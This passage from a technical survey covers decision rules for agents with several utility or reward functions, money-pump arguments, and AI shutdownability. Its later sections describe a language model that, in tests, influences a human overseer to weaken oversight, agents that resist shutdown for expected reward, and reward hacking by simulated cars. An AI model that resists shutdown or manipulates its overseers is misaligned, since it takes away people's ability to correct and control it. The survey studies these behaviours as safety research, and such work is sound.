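The antagonist's lead is an estimate of the protagonist's regret, so the system approximates minimax regret over the reward set. Because direct estimates of the lead were too noisy, Zhou and Li train the reward function on approximations with known error bounds.

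The researchers combined the method with several existing ways of learning from demonstrations. In two small grid worlds where the agent sees only nearby squares, it learned good policies from ten demonstrations with less practice than the methods it extended. One version also did so from a single demonstration. The method outperformed the baselines when the demonstrations came from a maze with one barrier and the agent had to learn in mazes with two or three barriers or in a four-room layout. On simulated robots, it matched an existing method's performance with fewer rounds of training.

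In a further test, the agent could not act in the environment during training and learned only from recorded data. The baseline was a method called RECOIL. The averages over four random seeds, with their spread, were:

| Simulated robot | RECOIL | With the adversarial reward search |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 106.87 ± 2.69 | 111.16 ± 0.51 |
| HalfCheetah | 80.84 ± 17.62 | 92.94 ± 0.10 |
| Walker2d | 108.40 ± 0.04 | 108.40 ± 0.12 |
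| Ant | 113.34 ± 2.78 | 121 ± 5.86 |

The largest gain, on HalfCheetah, is smaller than the spread of the baseline's results. With only four seeds, one or two poor baseline runs could account for much of that gain. The improvement in consistency may matter more than the size of the gain.

These comparisons measure each policy's return under the environment's own reward function, not its range of returns over the reward set, so they don't test total domination or its weak version. A policy could do better in every comparison without totally dominating any other.

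### When the regret estimate is wrong

How well an adversary of this kind works depends on how well it estimates regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how much this matters in experiments on agents that learn the wrong goal. Their adversary chooses mazes, and the reward function is fixed and known, but the adversary also has to estimate how well the best policy could do.

They varied the share of training mazes in which the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour. Training on random mazes taught the wrong goal until this share reached about 10% in two of the three tasks and about 1% in the third. In the task where the cheese is usually in the corner, every regret-based method learned the right goal at 1%. The most flexible adversary, when given the exact best return for each maze, succeeded in all three tasks at every nonzero share they tried, down to 0.001%.

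With estimated returns, the same adversary failed in the most complex task, where a mouse collects keys to open chests, and did worse than training on random mazes. It estimated the best return in a maze from the highest return the agent had achieved there. When chests were rare, the agent seldom did well by chance, so the adversary underestimated the agent's regret in the mazes that mattered. Zhou and Li's antagonist could fail in the same way if it never finds a good policy for some reward function, because the protagonist's regret under that function would then look small.

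### Repairing a reward function

Asking people can shrink the reward set directly. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a human-written reward function that may have loopholes. In one of their tests, a reward for high average speed on a motorway teaches autonomous cars to block the on-ramp so that nobody can merge. Their method learns a correction from people's preferences between pairs of runs. It avoids changing rewards that already agree with those preferences, and otherwise mainly lowers the reward of the rejected run.

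In the theoretical version, a run's return is a weighted sum of known features, and the preferences leave a region of possible weights. The algorithm keeps a set of policies it cannot yet rule out, and asks for a preference between the two whose features differ most in the directions where the weights are least certain. It can instead compare a reference policy with the policy that is best under the current reward function, if both are in the set and their features differ almost as much in those directions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that the total regret over T rounds grows roughly with the square root of T, so four times as many rounds roughly halve the average regret per round.

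They describe the set as the policies that remain potentially optimal, but their formula tests for maximality, because it allows the weights that make a policy at least as good as an alternative to differ for each alternative. The two tests agree if the algorithm considers all randomised policies.

In their experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues switched off this part of the algorithm because computing the set is intractable for complex reward functions. They instead always compared the reference policy with the current best policy. Over three seeds and four tasks (motorway traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and a small gardening game), this version matched or beat every alternative by the end of training. After two corrections, it was clearly ahead in every task except traffic, where it equalled one of the alternatives. The experiments used simulated preferences instead of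 human ones. The results support the correction method but provide no evidence about whether tracking potentially optimal policies helps.

In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) study how large the initial set of reward functions can be if a model is to learn from preferences which responses are acceptable. Their model picks one of several candidate responses, each either acceptable or not. The set of reward functions *shatters* d pairs of responses, with both responses in a pair answering the same prompt, if, for every way of choosing one response from each pair, some function in the set accepts the chosen responses and rejects the others. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the model can learn to pick acceptable responses, whichever function in the set is right, exactly when there is a limit to how many pairs the set can shatter.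 A finite set always has such a limit, because shattering d pairs requires at least 2ᵈ functions.

The result also assumes that the model generating the candidates has at least some fixed chance of producing an acceptable response. If that chance is 20%, 24 candidates will include an acceptable one at least 99% of the time.

### Training against the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use maximin instead of regret. They assume that the true reward has a known correlation ρ with a proxy, the reward function available for training. The correlation holds only for the situations and actions that occur under a reference policy. Their reward set contains every function that has this correlation and has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy. Fixing the mean and variance gives the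 functions the common zero and unit that maximin needs.

The adversary then has an exact solution. Every function in the set is ρ times the proxy plus √(1 − ρ²) times a part uncorrelated with the proxy. The worst uncorrelated part is lowest where the agent departs most from the reference policy. A policy's worst case is therefore

ρ · m − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − m²),

where m is its average proxy reward and χ² measures how far its visit frequencies are from the reference policy's. The formula does not cover actions that the reference policy never takes, where the correlation says nothing and the reward could be arbitrarily bad.

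Liu and colleagues compared this method with ORPO, which maximises the proxy with a penalty for departing from the reference policy. Both need an estimate of the visit frequencies, usually from a neural network, so they also tested ORPO with a better-trained network. They used five seeds in each of five environments:

| Environment | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: ORPO, better estimates | Worst case: maximin | True reward: ORPO | True reward: maximin |
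|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | -19,600 | -13,500 | -268 | 16.9 | 12.7 |
| Pandemic | -5.3 million | -4.5 million | -63 | -1.0 | 1.3 |
| Glucose | -27.5 | -8.8 | -1.7 | 6,000 | 6,300 |
| Language model | -1.84 | not tested | -0.10 | 8.3 | 5.4 |
| Tomato garden | -1.51 | -1.09 | -1.37 | 6.3 | 4.6 |

Maximin training improved the worst case over ordinary ORPO in all five environments, but the true reward fell in three of them. In the tomato garden, ORPO with better estimates had a better worst case than maximin, but these figures leave out actions that the reference policy never takes, and ORPO took more of them. The worst case also depends on the choice of ρ. In the traffic task, a policy trained for a correlation of 0.9 had a worst case of about −95,000 when the correlation was 0.3.

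The reference policy scores exactly 0 under every function in the set because of how Liu and colleagues set the zero. Its worst case is therefore better than every worst case in the table, so training did not find the maximin policy. Applying maximin exactly would mean choosing the reference policy over all the trained ones, which would be a poor choice here because the maximin-trained policies all have a true reward above 0.

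Because of the zero, a policy totally dominates the reference policy exactly when its worst case is above 0, which is also the condition for strict dominance. No policy in the table meets this condition. Liu and colleagues also trained policies for a smaller set, which contains only weighted sums of the features in the proxy. Over that set, the worst cases were 0.20 in the traffic task and 0.65 in the pandemic task, so these policies totally dominate the reference policy. When they used the features of the true reward instead, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17, and neither policy dominated the reference policy any longer.

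## Sequences of choices and the risk of exploitation

An agent that faces a series of decisions usually has too many complete plans to list and compare. With backward induction, it instead starts with the last decisions, discards the bad options there, and works back to the first using only what is left. This finds the best plan if the agent has one utility function. An agent with a set of utility functions keeps a set of options at each stage, and the criterion it uses to discard options determines whether it ends up with the right plans.

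### Planning backwards

De Cooman and Troffaes (2005) showed in *Dynamic Programming for Deterministic Discrete-Time Systems with Uncertain Gain* that total domination can fail here. Suppose the agent collects a gain worth 0 under u1 and 10 under u2, and then must choose between D and E.

| | D | E | Does D totally dominate E? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choice alone | (3, 5) | (-2, -1) | yes, since 3 > -1 |
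| With the earlier gain | (3, 15) | (-2, 9) | no, since 3 < 9 |

Backward induction discards E at the choice itself, but a comparison of complete plans keeps it. Strict dominance rules out E under both methods, because D is better than E by 5 under u1 and by 6 under u2, with or without the gain.

The gain has the same effect as moving the zero point of u2, which can undo total domination but never strict dominance. If the gain is positive and occurs under u2 alone, D still totally dominates E only if the gain is smaller than 4, the difference between D's worst case and E's best case.

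An earlier loss can instead create total domination. On its own, C does not totally dominate D, but after a loss of 3 under u2, the plans ending in C and D are worth (4, 4) and (3, 2), and the first totally dominates the second.

De Cooman and Troffaes give an example in which an earlier gain of (2, 0) is followed by a choice between (0, 0) and (−1, −1), so the possible totals are (2, 0) and (1, −1). They write that (2, 0) does not beat (1, −1), but this is a slip, because they also count a plan as better if it is at least as good in every state of the world and better in one. The example does work if total domination is the only criterion.

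Maximin fails too. After the same gain of (2, 0), suppose the choice is between (0, −1) and (−2, 0). Considering only these two options, maximin picks the first, because its worst case is −1 rather than −2. But the complete plans are worth (2, −1) and (0, 0), and between those maximin picks the second. De Cooman and Troffaes prove that backward induction does work for maximin if worst cases add up from stage to stage, as they do when a separate, unrelated unknown affects each stage. They suspect that most work on planning with maximin tacitly assumes this. A single unknown reward function covering the whole run does not meet the condition. Total domination can fail even when the condition holds, since a gain anywhere between 0 and 10 still leaves D worth as little as 3 and E as much as 9.

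### Why maximality and E-admissibility work

For maximality and E-admissibility, backward induction finds exactly the same plans as a full comparison. Huntley and Troffaes (2011) prove this for trees that contain chance events as well as decisions, in *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions*. They assume one utility function and a closed convex set of probability distributions, each of which gives every state a positive probability.

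With settled probabilities and a set of utility functions, the argument is short. Suppose the agent reaches a later decision with probability π > 0, and p strictly dominates q there. Replacing q with p changes the complete plan's expected utility under each function u by

π · (u(p) − u(q)),

which is positive for every u. So no plan that includes q is maximal. Similarly, if a complete plan is best under some u, then its continuation at every decision it may reach is also best under u, because a better continuation would improve the plan. Discarding options at later stages therefore loses no acceptable plan. The agent then applies the criterion again at the first decision, which removes any unacceptable plans that are left. If π is zero, replacing q changes nothing and the argument breaks down, as it does for ordinary expected utility.

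Huntley and Troffaes find four conditions that a criterion must meet for backward induction to work on every tree. Total domination and maximin each violate just one, which concerns chance. It requires that an option unacceptable at a decision remain unacceptable when chance determines whether the agent faces that decision or gets a fixed alternative. Suppose the agent chooses between D and E if a fair coin lands heads, and gets B if it lands tails. The plan to choose D is worth (1.5, 8.5) and the plan to choose E is worth (−1, 5.5). The first plan does not totally dominate the second, because its lowest value, 1.5, is below the second's highest, 5.5.

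Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, call it incoherent choice when an agent, at a later decision, discards an option that might have been acceptable from the start. They note that maximality and E-admissibility never lead to incoherent choice, but they construct a decision tree in which total domination does.

Troffaes concluded that maximality and E-admissibility are preferable to total domination for sequential problems, since backward induction can save an exponential amount of work. But total domination can still serve as a first filter, as it does for a single choice. Huntley and Troffaes show that if the agent discards options by total domination at the later stages and then applies maximality to the remaining plans, it gets exactly the maximal plans. The same holds for E-admissibility.

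Huntley and Troffaes give the example of a walk in the Lake District. Taking a waterproof is worth 10 if it rains and 15 if it doesn't, and leaving it behind is worth 5 if it rains and 20 if it doesn't. The walker can first buy a newspaper with a forecast. With exact probabilities, the newspaper is worth buying at any price below 1.2. Huntley and Troffaes then allow a 10% chance that the probabilities are wrong in some unknown way. Under maximality, the walker must then buy the newspaper if it costs less than 0.58, must not buy it if it costs more than 1.58, and may do either in between. At every price, a walker who buys the newspaper follows the forecast. Backward induction reaches this answer by comparing at most three plans at a time instead of six.

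### Trading A+ for B and B for A

Suppose an agent holds A+, an improved version of A worth (13, 1), and a trader offers B, worth (0, 12), in exchange. The agent ranks neither above the other and accepts. The trader then offers A, worth (12, 0), for B. The agent ranks neither of these above the other either, and accepts again. It has given up A+ for A and is worse off by 1 under both functions.

| Plan | u1 | u2 |
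|---|---|---|
| Keep A+ | 13 | 1 |
| Swap for B and keep B | 0 | 12 |
| Swap for B, then for A | 12 | 0 |

Maximality applied to complete plans rules out the double swap, because keeping A+ strictly dominates it. Total domination does not rule it out, because the worst case of A+ is 1 and the best case of A is 12. An agent that relied only on total domination could even swap A+ for A directly.

The theorem on backward induction does not protect an agent that reconsiders its plan. An agent might swap A+ for B, intending to keep B. At the second offer, A+ is no longer available, and A and B are both acceptable under either maximality or E-admissibility. Huntley and Troffaes acknowledge that an option acceptable at a later decision may be unacceptable as part of a complete plan, and that only the agent's resolve keeps it to the plan.

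### The money-pump argument for completeness

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent paying for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, examines the trades above as an argument that rational preferences must be complete. With the options renamed, the argument runs as follows:

1. It is irrational to end up with A, knowing the offers in advance, when one could have kept A+.
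2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one choice in the sequence is irrational. Gustafsson calls this the Principle of Rational Decomposition.
3. Neither swap is irrational, because the agent prefers neither option in either pair.
4. So the agent's preferences are irrational.

The money pump works against any gap in preferences that remains when one option is made slightly worse. Gustafsson treats this persistence as what distinguishes such a gap from indifference, much as in the small-improvement argument.

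Gustafsson's case for step 2 is that nobody chooses a whole sequence at once. If every single choice is permissible, then the irrationality of the sequence never guides the agent away from completing it. Wlodek Rabinowicz has proposed a counterexample, which fits u1 and u2 well. The first swap is an improvement under u2 and the second is an improvement under u1, so each has something in its favour, but the two swaps together make things worse under both functions. Gustafsson replies that this assumes an agent that does not look ahead. Rabinowicz suggested giving the agent a false belief that it will keep B, but Gustafsson thinks this still leaves the original question of what would stop the agent at the moment of the second swap.

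The answer matters for other axioms too. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson argues that the standard money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete. The argument works if preferences must be complete but may be indeterminate, so that there is always a ranking but sometimes no fact about which one it is.

### A permitted loss and a forced one

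One reply is that the agent need not lose, since it may keep A+, or trade it for B and keep B. Gustafsson calls a pump *forcing* if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step, and he grants that this one is not forcing. The trader might end up having only exchanged B for A+.

No forcing pump is possible if the agent swaps only when it strictly prefers the new option. Every such swap raises utility under every function in the set, so no series of them can lower it. Schervish and colleagues prove a similar result for bets. A bet is favourable if the agent's rule requires taking it over no bet. No finite collection of favourable bets can produce a certain loss, whether the rule is maximin, maximality or E-admissibility. Each of these bets has a non-negative expected value under every distribution in the set, so the collection does too, which rules out a certain loss.

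But this reply is not very reassuring about an agent that settles unranked choices at random. If it decides each swap by tossing a fair coin, it ends up with A a quarter of the time. Once the agent holds B, a trader who keeps repeating the second offer will eventually get it to accept.

One could try to build a forcing pump by adding a principle of precaution, on which an agent should avoid a later choice if it could leave the agent worse off and could not leave it better off. Swapping A+ for B leads to such a choice. However, an agent that can count on itself to refuse A has little reason to avoid the choice, so the principle seems to make sense only if the agent has the weakness it is meant to guard against.

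### Rules that use the past

The agent could instead refuse any option that is worse than one it turned down earlier. After giving up A+ for B, it would refuse A, because A+ is better than A under both functions. The rule has to use strict dominance, since A+ does not totally dominate A.

Gustafsson considers a related idea, forward induction, in which the agent assumes that its past choices were rational. Giving up A+ was rational only if the agent was going to keep B, so it must keep B now.

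Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns the idea into a formal rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each decision, the agent finds the plans that are acceptable from there on and picks one that no other plan strictly dominated earlier. "Acceptable" is slightly stricter than "maximal" because the agent discards every option that is worse than another, and then every option it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. Petersen calls an agent *invulnerable* if its preferences never force it into a certain loss and it never accepts a certain loss, or passes up a certain gain, that its preferences merely permit.

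The results depend on how the agent looks ahead:

- A *myopic* agent considers only the current choice. With no chance events, its preferences cannot force it into a certain loss, even without the new rule.
- A *naive* agent picks the plan that looks best from where it stands, starts on it, and may pick again at the next decision. With the new rule it is invulnerable, provided the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
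- A *sophisticated* agent predicts its later choices and considers only plans it would carry out. It can still suffer a permitted loss under the ordinary rule. Under the new rule it is invulnerable, and this holds without the restriction on probabilities.
- A *resolute* agent chooses a plan once and keeps to it, so it is protected by construction.

The theorems do not require the preferences to be transitive, as long as they contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. The theorems do assume that the preferences stay the same over time and that the agent's probabilities are precise.

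The new rule only breaks ties among acceptable plans, so it never makes the agent take something it considers worse. Resolute choice can require the agent to do so, for example when a maximin agent must stick to the result of a coin toss it now regrets.

A cruder policy is never to swap unranked options. John Wentworth once defended it with the example of an agent that keeps whichever of two pizzas it already has. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell withdraw the defence and argue that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy. They are right about agents that follow this policy. Suppose such an agent holds C and will get one offer, which is A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. Accepting whichever offer comes gives it the randomised option that beats C under both functions. But an agent that compares complete plans will reject the plan of refusing both,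 so the example does not show that incomplete preferences themselves lead to a loss.

### Whether the preferences become complete in practice

An agent that has given up A+ for B and now refuses A behaves as though it preferred B to A. If it keeps filling in missing preferences this way, it might end up acting like an agent with a single utility function. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern. It matters to him because he is defending a proposal to use incomplete preferences in AI systems that accept being shut down.

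Petersen and Eric Chen answer that we must distinguish what an agent is permitted to choose from what it happens to choose. They imagine a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will stop, but it was still free to choose either at the start.

This argument applies only to agents that know which decisions they may face. For agents that do not, Petersen proves that, when there are no chance events, no gaps close unless new options appear. Even then, the number of options that the agent cannot rank against each other limits how many gaps can close, however many choices it faces.

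A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the paper's answer redefines the problem. The commenter argues that, under the rule, the agent completes all its preferences at the first step, when it picks its plan, rather than later.

The comment has a point about a single run. If the agent's plan is E-admissible, it is best under some function in the set, so an observer can describe everything the agent does with that one function. But this description doesn't capture what the agent would have done if its options had been different. Suppose someone improves B by 0.5 under both functions before the agent has chosen anything. An agent that was exactly indifferent between A+ and B would now have to take the improved B, but an agent with incomplete preferences may still take A+.

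The difference can also show up within one run if the agent learns of each offer only when it arrives. Suppose it swaps A+ for B, later swaps B back for A+, and then refuses the improved B, worth (0.5, 12.5). It has lost nothing and never took an option worse than one it had turned down. But if it judged each offer by a single function, the first two swaps would mean that A+ and B were equally good, and it would have to accept the improved B. If it had known all the offers in advance, u1 would explain the run, because the agent loses nothing by taking B if it can swap back.

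### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, gives a related argument about imprecise probabilities, in which the agent passes up a gain. Someone tells the agent that it will be able to take or refuse two bets, one straight after the other:

| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Second bet | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both | win $5 | win $5 |

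Suppose the agent's probabilities for H run from 20% to 80%. Each bet has an expected value that ranges from −$5 to $10, so maximality and E-admissibility both permit refusing it when the agent considers it alone. But refusing both bets means giving up a guaranteed $5. An agent with one precise probability would never refuse both, because the first bet has a positive expected value if that probability is below 60% and the second has one if it is above 40%. Elga concludes that perfectly rational agents always have precise probabilities.

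The result of Schervish and colleagues does not apply, because neither bet is favourable in their sense. The argument carries over to utility sets if u1 and u2 replace H and not-H. The offers are then worth (−10, 15) and (15, −10), and an agent who refuses both gives up a total of 5 under each function.

Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that agents with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. An agent that compares complete plans has four to choose from. Taking both bets strictly dominates refusing both, so the agent rules out refusing both at the start and keeps the other three plans. If it refuses the first bet, it must then take the second, even though it could have refused the second if that bet had been offered alone.

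A critic can object that refusing the first bet changed nothing the agent cares about. The agent has the same money and evidence as someone who never saw that bet, so why should it have to choose differently? Gustafsson raises the same question about the swap of B for A.

Losses of this kind can occur without bets or a trader. Suppose an agent chooses from the original six options five times, and the utilities add up. C is maximal each time, but choosing it five times gives a total of (20, 35), while choosing A twice and B three times gives (24, 36), which is higher on both utility functions. Repetition lets the agent mix A and B without randomising, so maximality over complete plans rules out choosing C every time, even though maximality permits C in each choice considered separately.

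### What the theorems leave open

The theorems show that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid all these losses if it compares complete plans and lets earlier choices settle some later ones, but they do not show that it is rational to choose this way. Kikuti and colleagues take the opposing view that a choice should depend only on what lies ahead, partly because an agent with limited resources often cannot compare every complete plan at the start. For maximality and E-admissibility, backward induction removes much of this difficulty, but the agent still has to remember which plans it ruled out.

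On the view that only the future counts, an agent holding B may take A, whatever it gave up before. The money-pump argument depends on this view and on the claim that a loss the agent could have avoided shows its preferences to be irrational. Someone who thinks that earlier plans constrain later choices will reject the argument at step 3, because the second swap completes a plan the agent had reason to rule out. This position has one clear advantage here, which is that the agent loses nothing by its own lights if it keeps B, since it does not prefer A.

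The weights on u1 and u2 suggest a reason to take past choices into account that does not depend on the authority of plans. Giving up A+ for B makes sense only if the weight on u1 is at most 11/24, and giving up B for A only if it is at least 1/2. In the utility version of Elga's case, refusing the first offer requires a weight of at least 0.6, and refusing the second requires a weight of at most 0.4. In both cases, no single weight supports the whole sequence. A robot that is unsure which utility function its owner has can avoid both losses by picking any weight it has not ruled out and keeping to it. Someone who has no exchange rate between two values to discover can also avoid the losses by fixing a weight, but may reasonably say that the weight is only a device for staying consistent.

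## AI assistants whose users cannot rank every outcome

An assistant that doesn't know which utility function its user has can sometimes ask. Benavoli and colleagues study when a machine has reason to ask. They extend the off-switch game of Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues to users whose preferences are incomplete.

### An assistant that can defer

In the game, a person states preferences between some acts, and a robot uses these preferences to estimate the person's utility function. The robot then finds a new act that may improve on the status quo. It can carry out the act at once, do nothing, or propose the act and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off. For example, if a shop assistant usually refunds customers immediately, the robot might propose asking for the product back first. The robot's payoff is the person's utility.

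Suppose the new act is equally likely to be better or worse than the status quo by 10. Acting at once and doing nothing are both worth 0 on average. Deferring to a person who never errs is worth 5, because the person blocks the act when it is worse. If the robot is instead certain that the act is better by 10, and the person errs one time in five, acting is worth 10 and deferring only 8. The general results for a single utility function are:

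| | Person never errs | Person sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| Robot certain of the utility function | deferring ties for best | deferring is never best |
| Robot uncertain | deferring is always best | depends on the case |

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty deferred in some simulations.

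### What forced choices look like to the learner

Companies often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, usually without letting those people say that the answers are incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues argue that forcing a choice makes a rational person look error-prone.

In their model, a person with two utility functions who must still choose takes a weighted average of them, with a weight that varies slightly between occasions. Suppose the person's weight on u1 in the six-option example averages 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.05. They pick A over B when the weight is above one half, about 84% of the time, and B otherwise. They always pick C over D, because C is better under both functions. A learner that assumes a single utility function will treat the reversals between A and B as mistakes.

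If this learner is certain that the right weight is 0.55, it values A at 6.6 and B at 5.4. Deferring is worth only about 6.4 because the person would sometimes pick B, so the robot takes A without asking. It does this even though the person made no mistake and does not rank A above B.

This argument holds only if the robot is certain. An uncertain robot may still defer to a person who seems to be making a mistake, but deferring is no longer guaranteed to be best.

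### Keeping several utility functions

Benavoli and colleagues address this by letting the person return both options and having the robot learn several utility functions. They give two rules a person might follow when choosing from a set: the Pareto version of maximality, and E-admissibility without blends. Apart from ties, the two rules agree on pairs, so only choices from larger sets can show which rule a person follows.

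In one test, the robot recovered two hidden functions from 100 such choices, but only up to increasing transformations, which can stretch one part of a scale more than another. This doesn't affect maximality or E-admissibility without blends, because both compare outcomes within one function at a time. It can change the result of E-admissibility with blends. Suppose the learned version of u1 gives C a 10 instead of a 4 and leaves A at 12 and B at 0. C is then worth 8.5 under the equal blend, while A and B are each worth 6, so C becomes E-admissible. Total domination is also unreliable here because it needs a common scale.

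Benavoli and colleagues also discuss people who say "neither" because two answers are too close to tell apart. One utility function with a threshold can represent this limited discernment. A and B, however, are far apart under both functions, so a learner that treated them as nearly equal would misrepresent the person's preferences.

With several utility functions, the person in the game keeps the status quo unless the new act is better under every function. The paper concludes that deferring to a person who never errs is again never dominated, but this can fail when the robot is uncertain. Suppose the act's gains under u1 and u2 are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean and standard deviation of 1. Under each function, the expected gain is 1 from acting at once and about 0.91 from deferring, because the person also blocks acts that are better under one function and worse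 under the other. Acting at once therefore strictly dominates deferring.

The proof assumes the person can take the better result under each function separately, but they have to accept or reject the whole act. If they instead allowed every act that wasn't worse under both functions, deferring would be worth about 1.01 in this example. But if the mean gains were −1, the same policy would make deferring worse than doing nothing. The person's policy for unranked pairs therefore matters as much as whether the robot asks.

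Whether the robot may defer also depends on the criterion. Suppose B is the status quo, A is the new act, the robot knows both utility functions, and the person sometimes errs. Deferring is then a lottery between A and B. According to the paper, deferring is always dominated in this situation, though it notes that its results are for cases where one action is strictly better. But maximality permits this lottery, just as it permits a fair coin toss between A and B, and E-admissibility permits it only if the set includes the equal blend.

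### When reward models disagree

A learner may also have several reward functions because its training is unreliable. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same preference data with the same settings. The models gave widely different scores to the same answer.

One new training method uses the average score but limits how far training can move the policy on answers whose scores vary a lot. In a simulated choice among three options, ordinary training made the policy worse than its starting point 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for the new method. Across 80 language-model training runs with each method, the new method also gave more consistent results.

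This model assumes that each answer has one true reward, observed with noise. In some experiments, Banerjee and colleagues instead asked language models to stand in for a diverse population and give a range of scores. That simulates disagreement between people, but not a person who cannot rank two answers.

The difference matters if someone applies the method to a utility set. Suppose u1 and u2 are two reward models, and the policy starts by choosing each of the six options equally often. C has an average score of 5.5 and a variance of 2.25, while D has an average of 4 and a variance of 1. One version of the method limits the squared changes in probability, each multiplied by the option's variance. A small update then raises D's probability about 1.6 times as much as C's, although both models score C higher. The method doesn't account for this agreement because it treats errors on different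 options as independent. An agent that acted only where the models agreed would shift probability from D to C.

### No preference about when to shut down

Designers may also want an AI system to have incomplete preferences. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes them as a safeguard against agents that resist shutdown. Petersen's work on money pumps was meant to support this proposal.

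Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between "trajectories", or possible lives, of the same length. An agent might prefer a short life with two paperclips to a short life with one, but it would have no preference between any short life and any long one. Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose it, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

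Under Thornley's proposal, the agent has no preference between a long life and a short one, and no improvement to either, however large, creates one. If the agent were indifferent instead, a single extra paperclip in the long life would give it a reason to resist shutdown. In most human examples of incomparability, a large enough improvement to one option does create a preference.

An agent that chose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown would still be dangerous. Thornley replies that a competent agent will never be certain how long it will run. Whatever it does, it will give every possible length some probability, so its choices are between lotteries over the same lengths. Thornley adds the principle that an agent that lacks a preference between several results will not give up anything to make one of them more likely. Someone with no preference among ice cream flavours, for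 instance, would not bribe the seller to rig a wheel that picks one.

In Thornley's example, an agent that wants paperclips can resist shutdown at a cost of one paperclip:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown, but only because resisting shifts probability from early to late shutdown. For any given shutdown time, allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip than resisting, so Thornley's agent allows it.

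This result requires more than incomplete preferences. Suppose the utility set contains every function of the form "paperclips, plus K if shutdown is late", where K can be any positive or negative number. This agent has no preference between lives of different lengths. Allowing shutdown is worth 1.2 + 0.1K and resisting is worth 1.8 + 0.9K, so resisting is better whenever K is above −0.75. Both maximality and E-admissibility therefore permit the agent to resist. The principle about not paying rules out resisting.

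An agent that follows that principle also can't satisfy all the axioms of the expected multi-utility theorem. Suppose the agent refuses to accept even a tiny loss to shift probability towards a longer life, and also refuses to accept one to shift it back. As the loss shrinks to zero, continuity makes the two distributions equally good, and independence then makes the agent indifferent between the two lives. But the proposal depends on the agent not being indifferent, so the agent must violate continuity or independence. Thornley wants to find conditions that developers can train into a system, so he may not mind if the result violates a standard axiom of rationality.

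With some further conditions, Thornley derives a stronger rule, under which the agent maximises expected utility as if it could not affect when it will shut down. For a finite set of lengths, the agent adds up the expected utility at each length. In the example, the sum is 4 for allowing shutdown and 2 for resisting. Utilities at different lengths need a common unit for this sum, but not a common zero. The sum also ranks all the lotteries over those lengths, so the agent's preferences are complete in deployment.

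### Tests on trained agents

*The Shutdown Problem*, an earlier statement of the proposal, suggests training agents by giving them less reward when they repeatedly choose lives of the same length. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tested this on simple agents. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to neural networks and a small language model.

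The agents collect coins in small grids, where pressing a button delays shutdown and so makes the run longer. Each agent plays the same grid 32 times. If it chooses the short run in its first two attempts, then with the settings used for the grids, a third short run earns 0.9 times the usual reward, while a long run earns about 1.11 times. Because the agent cannot remember its earlier choices, its best strategy is to choose the length at random and then collect as many coins as possible.

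Cullen and colleagues measured neutrality and usefulness in grids and prompts that the agents had not seen in training. Neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses two lengths equally often. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

| Agent | Usefulness, standard reward | Usefulness, new reward | Neutrality, standard reward | Neutrality, new reward |
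|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained with PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Network trained with A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.97 |

PPO and A2C are standard training algorithms. Cullen and colleagues had not expected the new reward to make agents more useful. They suggest that choosing at random prevents agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

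A further test, closer to the real concern, gave the language model 100 prompts in which it could influence a human overseer. Doing so brought a higher expected reward but reduced oversight, while the alternative kept oversight and brought a higher reward at each length. The model influenced the overseer 91% of the time after standard training and 47% of the time after the new training. This is a large improvement, but an agent that followed Thornley's theory would never have influenced the overseer. The 47% rate looks more like the random choice that the theory says competent agents will avoid. Cullen and colleagues leave to future work whether agents trained in this way refuse to give up reward for a later shutdown when outcomes are uncertain.

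### Objections to the proposal

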